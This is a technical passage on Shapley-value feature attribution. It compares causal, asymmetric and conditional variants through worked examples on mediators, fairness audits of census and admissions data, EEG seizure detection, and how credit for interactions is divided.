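When mediators interact, adding more of them can also raise the root's score. Suppose the root and its m parallel mediators are all 0 in the baseline and all 1 in the case being explained, with each mediator copying the root. If the model outputs 1 whenever at least one mediator is 1, any feature alone can produce that output, so the root scores 1/(m + 1). If it outputs 1 only when every mediator is 1, the root adds 1 unless all the mediators come before it in the ordering, so it scores m/(m + 1). With three mediators, the scores are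 1/4 and 3/4. The root's total effect is 1 in both models (worked here).

Real mediators often block only part of a cause's influence. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that checks women's credit much less often than men's and rejects any applicant it has not checked. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. With gender and credit as the only features, causal Shapley values assign 0.107 of the responsibility to gender and 0.174 to credit. When "failed a credit check" is added as a third feature, gender falls to 0.097, credit rises slightly to 0.176 and the failed check gets 0.007. Gender loses only about a tenth of its score because it still affects whether a check takes place.

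For Bob, who did fail the check, the extra feature makes the calculation impossible. Some coalitions set his check to "failed" and draw his credit at random, which produces applicants with good credit who failed a credit check. Such applicants can't exist in this example, so they have no expected outcome. A trained model would probably return some number for them, but it would mean as little as the prediction for a never-married husband.

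### Variables that lead nowhere

Rain also increases umbrella sales, which have no effect on the pavement. Adding umbrella sales to the features doesn't change the other features' causal Shapley values. Setting umbrella sales doesn't change any coalition's value, and *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proves that adding such a feature leaves the others' Shapley values unchanged. Their conditional Shapley values can change, however, because high umbrella sales are evidence of rain.

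That proof does not cover ASV, because it holds only when all orderings have equal weight. Suppose two unrelated causes, A and B, each equal 1 half the time, and the model outputs 1 only if both do. When both equal 1, each scores 0.375. Now add D, an effect of A that the model does not use. ASV allows the orderings A-B-D, A-D-B and B-A-D, so A comes before B in two out of three. A's score falls to 0.333, B's rises to 0.417, and D gets zero (calculated for this report). Adding an irrelevant variable has moved credit from its own cause to an unrelated feature by changing how often each cause comes first.

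### Adding a cause upstream

Credit can also shrink when a variable is added upstream. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) considers a model that predicts lung cancer, then adds the genotype of a person's parents as a cause of an existing variable. The scores of that variable and of the one it affects have to change, because the total is fixed and the parents' genotype now receives a share.

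To measure this, we add an earlier cause U to the season and temperature chain. U has a total effect of 1.5 on the prediction. The table lists our calculated scores in causal order.

| Features | Causal | ASV |
|---|---|---|
| Season, temperature | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Season, M, temperature | 0.67, 1.67, 3.67 | 2, 2, 2 |
| U, season, temperature | 0.5, 0.75, 4.75 | 1.5, 0.5, 4 |

Causal Shapley values credit U with a third of its effect, and the credit for the season and the temperature falls by 0.25 each. Under ASV, U gets credit for its full effect of 1.5, all of which comes out of the season's credit, leaving 0.5. If U determined the season exactly, the season's credit under ASV would be zero.

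Adding variables downstream of a root therefore does not reduce its ASV credit, but adding them upstream can. The scores depend on where the user starts the causal chain, and almost any root cause has causes of its own. In a chain, each new variable's ASV credit comes from the next listed variable downstream, whereas causal Shapley values spread the loss more widely.

### Why no node score can satisfy both ends

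No node-based method whose scores obey efficiency can give a root its total effect and also give the last variable its direct effect. Two identical copies are enough to show this (worked here).

Suppose the model uses only the second copy, and the prediction is 1 unit above the baseline. Setting the first copy changes the output by 1, so its total effect is 1. Changing the second copy alone also changes the output by 1, so its direct effect is 1. If the scores equaled these effects, they would sum to 2, but efficiency requires them to sum to 1.

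In a longer chain, the middle copies' scores would have to sum to −1 to make up the difference. Efficiency alone permits this, but the explanation would be strange, since setting a middle copy to its value can only raise the prediction or leave it unchanged. If we also require that such a feature never gets a negative score, the conflict holds for chains of every length.

This argument holds however a method fills in missing features and whichever orderings it uses. ASV satisfies the condition at the top of the chain, marginal values satisfy the one at the bottom, and any mixture of the two satisfies neither. Wang and colleagues avoid the conflict by crediting the links between variables, so the same unit of credit can count on every link it passes along.

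Another option is to give up efficiency. In the three-variable chain, the total effects of season, sunlight and temperature are 2, 4 and 6. They sum to 12 rather than 6, but the effects of season and temperature do not change when the user adds sunlight. Urbaniak and colleagues use a more elaborate score called probabilistic causal impact. It measures how far the outcome would typically move if someone changed a cause, minus how far it would move if the cause kept its value.

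In their relay example, this score is 0.249 for X and 0.283 for M, and the sum exceeds the 0.5 that Shapley values divide. They describe the small gap between X and M as fragile and acknowledge that ranking M above X is only a convention. Their score also needs a fitted model that can simulate counterfactual outcomes, while causal Shapley values need only data and a causal graph. Because their score averages over sets of candidate causes, it may well depend on which variables the user lists.

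### Is a score only a share?

A defender of causal Shapley values can reply that shrinking is not an error. When three people split a bill instead of two, each pays less, but the total stays the same.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between dividing up one prediction and estimating an average causal effect. In its example, a model predicts heart attacks from body-mass index and sleep. One person has an index of 30 and sleeps 5 hours, and another has an index of 25 and sleeps 7. If each extra index point adds 1 percentage point of risk on average and each lost hour adds 2, the average effects sum to 9 points. But the first person's predicted risk is 11 points higher than the second's, because the effects of high weight and poor sleep compound each other. An attribution method has to divide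 all 11 points, for example into 6.5 for weight and 4.5 for sleep.

I find this convincing for interactions, where the extra 2 points belong to neither feature alone. But the copy chain has no interaction, only a single influence that passes through several variables, and the number of shares depends on how many of them someone chose to list. Sun and colleagues also do not think causal Shapley values give the right shares, because setting an effect credits it with influence it inherited from its causes.

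The defence also conflicts with Heskes and colleagues' view that the scores estimate total effects. One can call the score a share or an effect size, but a user who reads it as an effect size will be wrong by a factor that depends on how many variables are listed.

Even as shares, the scores can mislead when people use them to rank features. Suppose the bike model also has a separate term for wind, which is unrelated to the season and contributes 0.8 on this day. The season, with a causal score of 1, ranks above the wind. Once the user adds the sunlight, the season's score drops to 0.67 and it ranks below the wind. ASV avoids this reversal, but under ASV the temperature's score falls from 4 to 2, so the temperature could drop below another feature in the same way (calculated for this report).

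Listing only the variables that the model reads would solve the problem by removing the sunlight, but it would also remove the season, which affects the prediction only through the temperature. The explanation would then give all the credit to the temperature, as marginal values do.

This matters more when the score concerns discrimination. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) estimates from real US mortgage data that race changes the probability of denial by 1.9 percentage points directly and by 6.1 points through variables such as credit score and debt relative to income. Ordinary SHAP scores for a classifier trained on the same data attribute only 0.8 points to race, because the indirect effect is credited to those other variables.

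As a rough illustration, suppose a model reproduced the two estimated effects exactly and additively. By this report's own calculation, ASV would give race all 8 points. Causal Shapley values would give it about 5 if every indirect route had one listed mediator, and about 3.9 if every route had two. A lender could therefore lower the reported role of race by describing its applicants in more detail, without treating anyone differently. An auditor who wants to know how much race matters should ask for the direct and indirect effects themselves.

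### Grouping variables

If the number of variables causes the problem, one remedy is to treat several variables as one feature, so that a coalition contains either the whole group or none of it. Grouping the sunlight with the temperature restores the original causal scores of 1 and 5, and grouping all n identical copies gives the group the full unit.

This works well when the variables are near-duplicates, like the two temperature variables in Olsen's bike example. It is also useful when one kind of variable vastly outnumbers the others. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) predict how long 845 colorectal cancer patients survive without a relapse in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. They treat the gene data as one feature alongside disease stage, age, gender and tumour site. A patient's genes then get one score, and the result does not depend on how many genes the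 laboratory measured.

The user still has to choose the groups, and the choice affects the scores. If we group sunlight with season instead, the group's causal score is 2 and temperature's is 4. The separate causal scores for season and sunlight summed to 2.33, so a group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. Under ASV the group gets 4, which does equal the sum of the separate scores in this chain. But ASV cannot handle a group of season and temperature that leaves out sunlight, because the group would have to come both before and after sunlight (worked here).

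Grouping also leaves open how to divide credit between a cause and its effect. Van de Wiel and colleagues ran a small simulation in which genes affect the outcome partly through the state of the disease, and measured how much of the variation in the outcome each variable explained. The genes were half as important as the disease state with symmetric Shapley values, and twice as important with asymmetric ones.

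## Income and college admissions: choosing which causes come first

In van de Wiel and colleagues' simulation, the genes overtook the disease state because the analysts put the genes first. The definition of ASV allows any weighting of the orderings, so the analysts could have put the disease state first instead. Frye and colleagues describe both options and use each in an experiment.

### Causes first or effects first

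The earlier sections used the distal weighting, which puts known causes before their effects. The proximate weighting keeps only the orderings in which effects come before their causes.

A cause's distal score measures how much the expected prediction changes when we learn the cause before any of its effects. Its proximate score measures how much the expected prediction still changes when we learn the cause after its effects. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical use for each. An engineer investigating slow phone connections would look for a distal cause, such as a badly configured base station. A social scientist predicting crime rates might prefer to credit income and education before the family background that shaped them.

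The bike example shows how much the two can differ. The scores below are for the model that uses both features, f = x₁ + 2x₂, on the day when it predicts 8 units above the baseline. They use conditional values, and the proximate row was calculated for this report.

| Weighting | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | 4 | 4 |
| All orderings | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| Proximate | 0.5 | 7.5 |

A cause's proximate score can differ from its direct effect, though the two are easy to confuse. In this model the season adds 2 units directly, but its proximate score is only 0.5, because the temperature comes first in the ordering and, as evidence of a warm season, is credited with the other 1.5. If we set the temperature instead of observing it, the season is credited with all 2 units.

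The order also matters with data from real patients. Van de Wiel and colleagues measured their cancer model by its C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts who relapses first. Guessing scores 0.5, and the full model scored 0.754. Retraining the model without any gene data lowered the C-index by only 0.023, to 0.731. Symmetric Shapley values credited the genes with 0.130. Placing the genes before the disease state raised their credit to 0.173 and lowered the disease state's credit from 0.091 to 0.062.

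The loss of 0.023 comes from retraining, so it is not strictly a proximate score, but it measures something similar. A hospital that already knows each patient's disease stage needs a number like this to decide whether to pay for gene tests. The 0.173 figure is more relevant to a biologist who thinks that genes drive the disease stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading either kind of Shapley value causally without further assumptions.

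### Sex and income in the census data

Frye and colleagues tested the distal weighting on the public Census Income dataset from the UCI repository. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy on the test set was 84.7%, compared with 76% for always predicting the larger income class.

In the income experiment, age, sex, native country and race come first, in any order, followed by the other eight features, including education, marital status and working class. This crude division is the only causal knowledge used. It leaves 967,680 of the roughly 479 million possible feature orderings.

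Frye and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole test set to make them global. Each score is the part of the model's accuracy attributed to one feature. "Accuracy" here has an unusual meaning, the average probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found this confusing. On this measure, someone who knew only how common the two income classes are would score about 64%.

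With marginal Shapley values, marital status mattered much more than relationship, a feature with categories such as "husband". With conditional Shapley values, the two features scored the same because each almost reveals the other. Sex had a relatively small symmetric score but the largest ASV score of all twelve features, about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

Frye and colleagues attribute this result to features further downstream. Sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly hours, and the network can use all of these. The result does not show that the network uses the sex column itself, because sex, like the season in the bike chain, can receive credit even if the model never uses it. Suppose a model uses only marital status and predicts a 45% chance of a high income for married people and 5% for everyone else. Half the people are men, and 60% of the men and 40%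 of the women are married. The average prediction is then 25% overall and 29% among men. For a married man, ASV gives sex 4 points and marital status 16, although the model would make the same prediction without the sex column.

Another NeurIPS reviewer worried that asymmetric Shapley values may describe the data better than the model, because they credit a cause more than its effect even when the model treats the two alike. That seems right, so someone checking whether the network has learned to penalise women directly needs a different score.

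Even as a description of the data, the result includes more than the effects of sex. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) traced gender unfairness in the same census data to age, working hours and marital status. Sex can affect a person's hours and marital status but not their age, so any age difference between the men and women in the data reflects who is in the sample. Frye and colleagues put age and sex on the same level, so sex comes before age in half of the orderings, and those orderings attribute any such difference to sex.

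### A fairness test with the order reversed

In their second experiment, Frye and colleagues asked whether a college discriminates against women. Women may be admitted less often only because more of them apply to competitive departments. Frye and colleagues treat department choice as a "resolving variable", meaning that gender may influence the choice and the choice may fairly influence admission. Any influence of gender on admission that does not pass through department choice counts as unresolved discrimination.

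To measure that influence, they put department before gender, which reverses the causal order. The third feature, a test score, can come anywhere, so three of the six orderings remain. Gender's score is the accuracy that gender adds once the department is known.

Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of applicants, half men and half women, with test scores that do not depend on gender. In both sets, 80% of women and 20% of men choose department 1. In the "fair" set, admission depends only on department and test score. In the "unfair" set, two thirds of men and one third of women also receive referrals, which improve their chances of admission but are not in the recorded data. They then trained a small neural network on each set.

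| | Fair set | Unfair set |
|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 62% | 64% |
| Women admitted | 38% | 36% |
| Accuracy of the network | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| Symmetric score for gender | Not zero | Not zero |
| Score for gender, department first | Practically zero | Above zero |

The admission rates look almost the same, and the symmetric scores can't be used to distinguish the two sets because gender gives information about department in both. Putting department first removes that information and leaves only the effect of the referrals.

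The distal weighting would have failed here because it puts gender first. By this report's calculation, which assumes a network that has learned the true probabilities, gender would receive about 2.8 points of accuracy in the fair set purely because it predicts department choice. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that the paper runs the causal order forwards for income and backwards for admissions without giving a rule for choosing between them. The two experiments do address different questions, since the income experiment covers everything connected with sex and the admissions test covers only what remains after a permitted explanation. But deciding which explanations to permit is a moral or legal judgement that a causal graph cannot supply.

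### A reversed sign in the admissions formula

The paper's appendix gives the probability of admission in the fair set as

$$P(Y=1)=\operatorname{sigmoid}(x_2+2x_3-1),$$

where x₂ is the test score, x₃ is the department, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Frye and colleagues describe department 1 as the more competitive one. In the formula, however, x₃ = 1 raises the chance of admission. Averaged over test scores, department 1 admits about 70% of its applicants and department 0 about 30%. Since most women apply to department 1, the formula as printed admits 62% of women and 38% of men, the reverse of the reported rates.

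Changing the expression to x₂ − 2x₃ + 1 reproduces the reported figures. The printed formula for the unfair set, x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ − 2 with x₄ for a referral, also fails to match the reported figures, admitting about 45% of men and 55% of women. Reversing the department's effect gives 66% of men and 34% of women, close to but not exactly the reported 64% and 36%.

The slip is probably a misprint and does not affect the argument. With either sign, gender adds nothing in the fair set once the department is known. In the unfair set, men have an advantage of about 11 points within each department, whichever department is harder to get into.

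A more practical problem is that the scores make that advantage look small. If the network learned the true probabilities from the corrected formula, gender would score slightly less than half a point of accuracy, compared with nearly 9 points for department (calculated for this report). Small differences in probability change accuracy very little, so a low score can hide a gap that applicants would consider large. The score also doesn't show which gender the referrals favour, because it would be the same if they favoured women by the same amount.

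### What the fairness test can miss

The test can miss discrimination because it conditions on the observed department instead of setting it. Suppose a college ignores departments and admits 60% of men and 40% of women, but department choice is strongly correlated with gender. For a man who applies to the mostly male department, the department raises the expected chance of admission from 50% to 56%, and gender adds only the remaining 4 points. Averaged over all men, 3.6 of the 10 points go to the department, which played no part in the decision. If every man applied to one department and every woman to the other, gender would get no credit and the college would pass the test. Setting the department would give gender all 10 points in both cases (calculated for this report).

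A score above zero is also open to interpretation. If the referrals in the unfair dataset were renamed "quality of portfolio", the extra influence would be legitimate, but gender would get the same score. A NeurIPS reviewer complained of a "hidden" definition of fairness, under which gender may be related to admission only through the other recorded variables. The test also relies on the user's judgement that the department is a fair channel, so it would not reveal a college that made a department harder to enter because women applied to it.

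Observing the department can even create a link between gender and admission. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain the mechanism with a blood-sugar test for diabetes. A patient's breakfast is no evidence about diabetes on its own. But if the patient's blood sugar is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it could also explain the reading. The conditional Shapley value therefore makes carbohydrates look protective.

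The same thing could happen in admissions. Suppose well-prepared students are more likely both to choose the competitive department and to get in, and nobody records preparation. If women choose that department more readily than men, the men who apply there will tend to be better prepared than the women. Gender then predicts admission within the department, even if the admissions office never looks at it. A network trained on these data would learn to use gender, so a positive score would describe the network correctly but mislead readers about the college. Martin and Haufe remove such associations by setting the other features when they score each one. However, their scores describe the outcome itself, and an auditor may need to explain a particular model.

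Kelen and colleagues object to how ASV treats interactions. Two features together sometimes predict more than the sum of what each predicts alone, and ASV gives this extra credit to whichever comes last, which in a fairness test is gender. If one department favours men by 20 points and another favours women by 20 points, with equal numbers of men and women applying to each, then neither gender nor department predicts anything alone. ASV still gives gender all the credit.

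Kelen and colleagues call such credit disproportionate. The result seems correct if it is read only as showing whether gender matters within departments, because it does matter in both. But comparing the size of gender's score with other scores is a problem, because overlapping information lowers gender's score, interactions raise it, and the two effects can't be separated using the final number alone.

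### One second of brain activity

The effect of coming first is easiest to see when many features carry the same information. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to recognise epileptic seizures from electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity in the brain. Each recording lasts one second and has 178 time steps. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a recording usually falls entirely inside or entirely outside one. The network was right 98.3% of the time.

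ASV used a single ordering, with the steps in time order. The ASV scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the other 153 add little once those are known. The symmetric scores varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording.

Frye and colleagues note that each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, so no part of it should be systematically more predictive than another. A simple model shows how the early steps can still get most of the credit. Suppose every step is an equally noisy reading of one hidden state, with noise as variable as the state. The first reading explains 1/2 of the variation in the state, the second adds 1/6, the third 1/12 and the 25th only 1/650. Symmetric scores would give every reading 1/179 (worked here). If we reversed the recording, the steps that had been last would get most of the credit.

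Frye and colleagues also computed the symmetric scores with marginal values and ASV with conditional ones, so some of the contrast may come from how they filled in the missing steps. The time order is not fully causal, because the early steps are the first evidence of the seizure rather than its cause.

Frye and colleagues also suggested that someone designing a faster seizure detector could use ASV to decide how much of the signal to record. When the steps are in a fixed order, the running total of their scores gives the accuracy the model can reach with the steps so far. The researchers checked this by training separate networks on the first step, the first two steps and so on, five times for each length, and the accuracies closely followed the running total. A NeurIPS reviewer replied that training one network on the shortened recording would probably take less computation, and saw little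 reason to discard the end of a recording.

### Counting and sampling the causal orderings

The EEG series needs only one ordering, but a looser causal graph can allow billions. Computing ASV one ordering at a time wastes most of the work, because a feature's contribution depends only on which features come before it and not on their arrangement. Van de Wiel and colleagues therefore sum over coalitions:

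$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{L(S)\,L\bigl(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\})\bigr)}{L(N)}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

L is the number of causally allowed orderings of a set of features, and the sum covers the coalitions that can precede feature i. Suppose genes G affect disease state D, and age C is unrelated to both. The allowed orderings are G-D-C, G-C-D and C-G-D. D follows only G in the first ordering and follows both G and C in the other two, so the coalitions {G} and {G, C} get weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

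A causal order can greatly reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate. The census experiment's 967,680 orderings involve only 271 different coalitions, compared with 4,096 without a causal order (calculated here). Kelen and colleagues used ten groups of features from a mobile phone network and a causal graph that allowed 1,134 orderings. They estimated each coalition's value by training a separate model on its features, and needed only 62 models.

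*Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026), a paper for the Argentine computing conference JAIIO, studies the same shortcut for tree-shaped graphs, in which each feature has at most one direct cause. A feature's ancestors always come before it and its descendants after it, so only unrelated features can come before it in some orderings and after it in others. One test case is Child, a standard example network simplified by removing some arrows. It has 741 billion causal orderings, but each feature has on average only about 2,003 different sets of predecessors. The paper's program found all of these sets in less than a second. They depend only on the graph, so the program can reuse them when the model changes.

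A causal order can also make an otherwise intractable calculation feasible. Suppose one root feature causes all the others, which are not otherwise connected to each other. Computing symmetric conditional values exactly is then intractable in general, even for a model that uses a single feature. ASV always puts the root first, and once the root is known, the remaining features are independent. Companeetz and colleagues prove that this makes ASV fast to compute for simple models such as decision trees.

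For larger graphs, the program draws a random sample of orderings. It builds each one from the left, choosing among the features whose causes are already in place. To make every complete ordering equally likely, it must choose each feature with probability proportional to the number of orderings that continue from it. If 100 orderings start with one feature, 300 with another and 200 with a third, the second should come first half the time. Counting these continuations is intractable for general graphs. Companeetz and colleagues have an exact method for graphs without loops (ignoring the direction of the arrows) and use a slower random procedure for other graphs.

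On the Child network, drawing 1,000 orderings took 1.1 seconds and drawing 30,000 took 10.8 seconds. With 1,000 orderings, the scores differed from the exact ones by about 8% on average, and the largest relative errors were for features with scores close to zero. That is accurate enough to find the main features, but the errors near zero are a weakness for a fairness test, which depends on telling a small score from zero.

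These times do not include estimating the model's expected output for each coalition, which is the harder part of many real problems. Companeetz and colleagues could calculate it exactly because they used decision trees and knew the distribution of the data. In a dense graph with a neural network, the user must estimate both the orderings and the expected outputs, and the errors add up.

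## Exclusive-or and root-cause analysis: unexpected results from asymmetric values

In the fairness test, ASV gave gender the extra credit for interactions because gender came last in the ordering. When causes come first, that credit goes to the feature furthest downstream, so people who use ASV to find root causes may instead find the variable nearest the output. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with two binary features, and Kelen and colleagues study the consequences for root-cause analysis.

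### Two features that matter only together

The exclusive-or function outputs 1 if two binary features differ and 0 if they agree. In the example of Heskes and colleagues, each feature equals 1 half the time, and ε measures how strongly the two depend on each other. They agree with probability (1 + ε)/2, so they are independent when ε is 0 and always equal when ε is 1. A model that has perfectly learned the function predicts 0 for the point (0, 0).

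Suppose X₁ causes X₂. If we set X₁ to 0, X₂ still responds as usual, so the two differ with probability (1 − ε)/2. Setting X₂ to 0 has no effect on X₁, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Features set to 0 | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)/2 |
| X₁ | (1 − ε)/2 |
| X₂ | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 |

If X₁ comes first, it adds nothing, and X₂ then adds −(1 − ε)/2. If X₂ comes first, it adds ε/2, and X₁ then adds −1/2. Causal Shapley values average the two orderings, while the asymmetric values use only the first:

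$$\text{causal: }\ \phi_1=-\tfrac14,\quad \phi_2=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}-\tfrac14\qquad\qquad \text{asymmetric: }\ \phi_1=0,\quad \phi_2=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}-\tfrac12$$

The scores are mostly negative because the prediction is below the average.

At ε = 0, the two features are unrelated and play identical roles in the model. Their causal scores are both −1/4, but their asymmetric scores are 0 for X₁ and −1/2 for X₂. If the user had declared no link, ASV would have used both orderings and given each feature −1/4. Declaring a link of zero strength therefore moves all the credit to X₂, or to X₁ if the user declares the link in the opposite direction.

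The jump in the asymmetric scores comes from adding the arrow, because any arrow, however weak, removes one of the two orderings that ASV would otherwise use. Once the arrow is there, these scores change smoothly with ε. Adding an arrow of zero strength doesn't change the causal scores, because setting a feature has no effect through that arrow.

This matters because a weak dependence is hard to distinguish from none. With 100 cases and no real dependence, an estimate of ε has a standard error of 0.1, so an estimate of 0.2 would not be very surprising. If ε is 0.2 and the user first attributes the dependence to a hidden common cause, both features score −0.2 under either method. Replacing the common cause with an arrow from X₁ to X₂ changes each causal score by 0.05 and each asymmetric score by 0.2 (calculated for this report).

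Heskes and colleagues also checked the result on trained neural networks. They ran 100 trials for each of several strengths ε. In each trial, they trained a network on 100 generated points and calculated the scores from the learned function and the observed frequencies. The causal scores of the two features were equal at ε = 0 and separated slowly as ε grew, while the asymmetric scores showed the jump. The jump therefore also appears with imperfect networks and small samples, but we cannot judge from this experiment which scores make the better explanation.

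Stronger links make the comparison less one-sided. The table gives the score of X₁ first.

| ε | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0 and −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 and 0 | 0 and −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |

At ε = 0.5, the two methods credit opposite features. At ε = 1, the features always agree, so the model outputs 0 in every real case and there is nothing to explain. ASV gives both features zero. Causal Shapley values are still −0.25 and 0.25, because setting X₂ alone can make the features disagree, which never happens naturally. Sun and colleagues object to interventions like this, which give an effect its value without the cause that may have produced it.

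Heskes and colleagues claim a clear advantage for causal values in this example only when the link is weak. Reversing the arrow changes each causal score by ε/2 and each asymmetric score by (1 − ε)/2 (calculated for this report), so the causal scores change more when ε is above 0.5. This limits Heskes and colleagues' broader claim that symmetric values are much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

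### Who gets the credit for an interaction

The interaction between two features is whatever their separate contributions do not account for:

$$\Delta=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

Symmetric Shapley values give each of two interacting features half of their interaction. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the general rule that all the features in an interaction share it equally. In any single ordering, the whole interaction goes to the feature that comes last. ASV places ancestors before their descendants, so an ancestor never gets any part of an interaction that includes one of its descendants. Sun and colleagues say that ASV lacks "externality".

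The same rule explains why ASV usually favours root causes. With two identical copies, the interaction is −1, and the second copy scores 0 because it receives all of that interaction. In the exclusive-or example at ε = 0, neither feature alone changes the expected output. The interaction is −1/2 and again goes entirely to the second feature, which this time gets all the credit.

ASV therefore credits root causes, as it is usually said to, when the cause and its effect carry overlapping information, but it credits the downstream effect when the two matter mainly in combination.

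### From single predictions to variance

Kelen and colleagues wanted to know how often this happens in regression, where a model predicts a number. They could not average each feature's scores over a dataset. With conditional values, the expected output given any set of features averages out to the mean prediction, so every feature's average score is zero. Kelen and colleagues point out that the common alternative, averaging the absolute scores, has no theoretical foundation.

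They replace the expected output with its squared error, (t − v(S))², where t is the true outcome. Averaged over the data, this is the variance that remains once the features in S are known. Let L(S) be the amount of variance that S removes. The interaction between feature i and the set B of features before it is then

$$W(i;B)=L(B\cup\{i\})-L(B)-L(\{i\}),$$

and in that ordering feature i gets credit for L({i}) + W(i; B). L is never negative. W is negative when the features mostly repeat each other and positive when they mostly work in combination, which Kelen and colleagues call a complex interaction.

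If the causal order allows only one ordering and the model predicts the conditional mean, the variance credited to a feature equals the average square of its local scores (worked out here). In the exclusive-or example at ε = 0, X₂ always scores either 1/2 or −1/2, so it is credited with a variance of 1/4, which is the whole variance of the output.

### When the second feature gets too much

Kelen and colleagues give three cases in which two features seem equally important, but ASV favours the second.

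- Neither feature predicts the target T alone, but the two together do. Exclusive-or is the standard case. The second feature gets everything.
- T = (2X₁ + 2X₂)², where X₁ and X₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The variance of T is 128. Knowing X₁ removes 32, and X₂ then gets the other 96.
- T = X₁X₂, with the same two features. Knowing X₁ leaves the expected value of T at zero, so X₂ again gets everything.

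In these cases, neither feature needs to cause the other, so a user could avoid the problem by not imposing an order. Kelen and colleagues show that the problem also arises with a real causal link. They let X₂ = X₁ + 2Y, where Y is independent noise, and T = (X₁ + X₂)². ASV again credits X₁ with 32 and X₂ with 96, although T depends equally on X₁ and Y.

I don't think this last case counts against asymmetry. Symmetric conditional values give X₁ only about 28, and symmetric causal values give it 35 (calculated here from the same squared errors). X₂ contains X₁, so X₂ alone removes about 104 of the 128 units, and the overlap between the two features is slightly larger than what they gain in combination. All these methods give X₂ most of the credit because it also contains the noise. An equal split would require scoring Y instead of X₂.

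### Restricting the model

Complex interactions belong to the features jointly, so Kelen and colleagues propose excluding them from the model. A generalized additive model sums separate functions of the individual features, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …. Each function can be nonlinear, but none can depend on more than one feature. They define restricted versions of L and W that measure the variance the best additive model can remove.

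Their first theorem covers independent features. In an additive model, the variance that two independent features remove together is the sum of what each removes alone, so their order no longer matters. In the exclusive-or and product cases, both features now get zero. In the squared case, each gets 32, and the other 64 units are listed separately as the result of a complex interaction.

The second theorem covers dependent features. Suppose the best additive prediction is F(X) + G(Y), where X and Y may be single features or groups. The restricted interaction then satisfies

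$$W^{r}(X;Y)\le -2\,\mathrm{cov}\bigl(F(X),G(Y)\bigr).$$

If the two parts tend to rise and fall together, the covariance is positive and the interaction must be negative. In that case, features that come first keep the shared credit, as users of ASV expect. If the covariance is negative, the theorem allows a positive interaction.

A fourth case shows that this can happen even in a linear model. Let A and B be independent standard normal variables, X₁ = 0.1A + B, X₂ = 0.1A − B, and T = A. Each feature is almost pure noise, but the noise cancels in the sum, so T = 5X₁ + 5X₂ exactly. If the user puts X₁ first, X₁ is credited with about 1% of the variance and X₂ with 99%. Kelen and colleagues consider the case unnatural because it requires both features to contain the same dominant noise.

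Restricting the model to an additive form solves the problem, but an additive model can't represent exclusive-or. With unrelated features it predicts 1/2 every time, so the two zeros are correct for that model but useless for explaining a network that has learned the function. Someone explaining an existing unrestricted model can use the additive one to see how much interaction there is, but still has to decide how to divide the credit for it among the features.

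For classification, Kelen and colleagues recommend explaining the model's log-odds, the input to the sigmoid function, because probabilities are rarely additive even when the underlying evidence is.

### Crime, air pollution and a phone network

Kelen and colleagues looked for complex interactions in five datasets. One covers 2,215 American communities, with 124 features and a violent crime rate for each. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 removes 7.58% of the variance in crime, and the share of men who have never married removes 9.22%. Together they remove 22.70%, more than the 16.80% sum of their separate contributions, even though their strong correlation (r = 0.79) would lead one to expect overlap.

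Whichever of the two comes second therefore gets far more than it would get alone. Marriage would get 15.12% after age, and age 13.48% after marriage. With additive models the pair removes only 10.83%, so in second place marriage would get 3.25% and age 1.61%.

Kelen and colleagues then measured all 7,626 pairs of features in the crime data. Complex interactions were common, but most disappeared when they used additive models. They traced the rest mainly to small samples and, in the air-pollution data, to poorly trained single-feature models. They found nothing like the cancelling-noise case.

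Pairs do not show how much interactions matter to a full model, so they also compared the variance each type of model leaves unexplained. In the middle column, features can interact within a group but not across groups.

| Dataset | Single features added up | Groups added up | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 40.6% | 38.6% | 38.0% |
| Air pollution in five Chinese cities | 83.3% | 73.4% | 62.5% |
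| Superconductor temperatures | 17.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Garment workers' productivity | 61.5% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Mobile network speed | – | 47.2% | 44.2% |

The groups are based on subject matter for crime and the mobile network and are random for the rest. Small differences in the table probably mean little. With 20 random groups, the restricted crime model left only 37.4% unexplained, less than the unrestricted model, even though an unrestricted model can represent everything a restricted one can. The 21-point gap for air pollution matters more. Interactions supply more than half of what that model explains, so dividing the credit for them differently could change the explanation a great deal.

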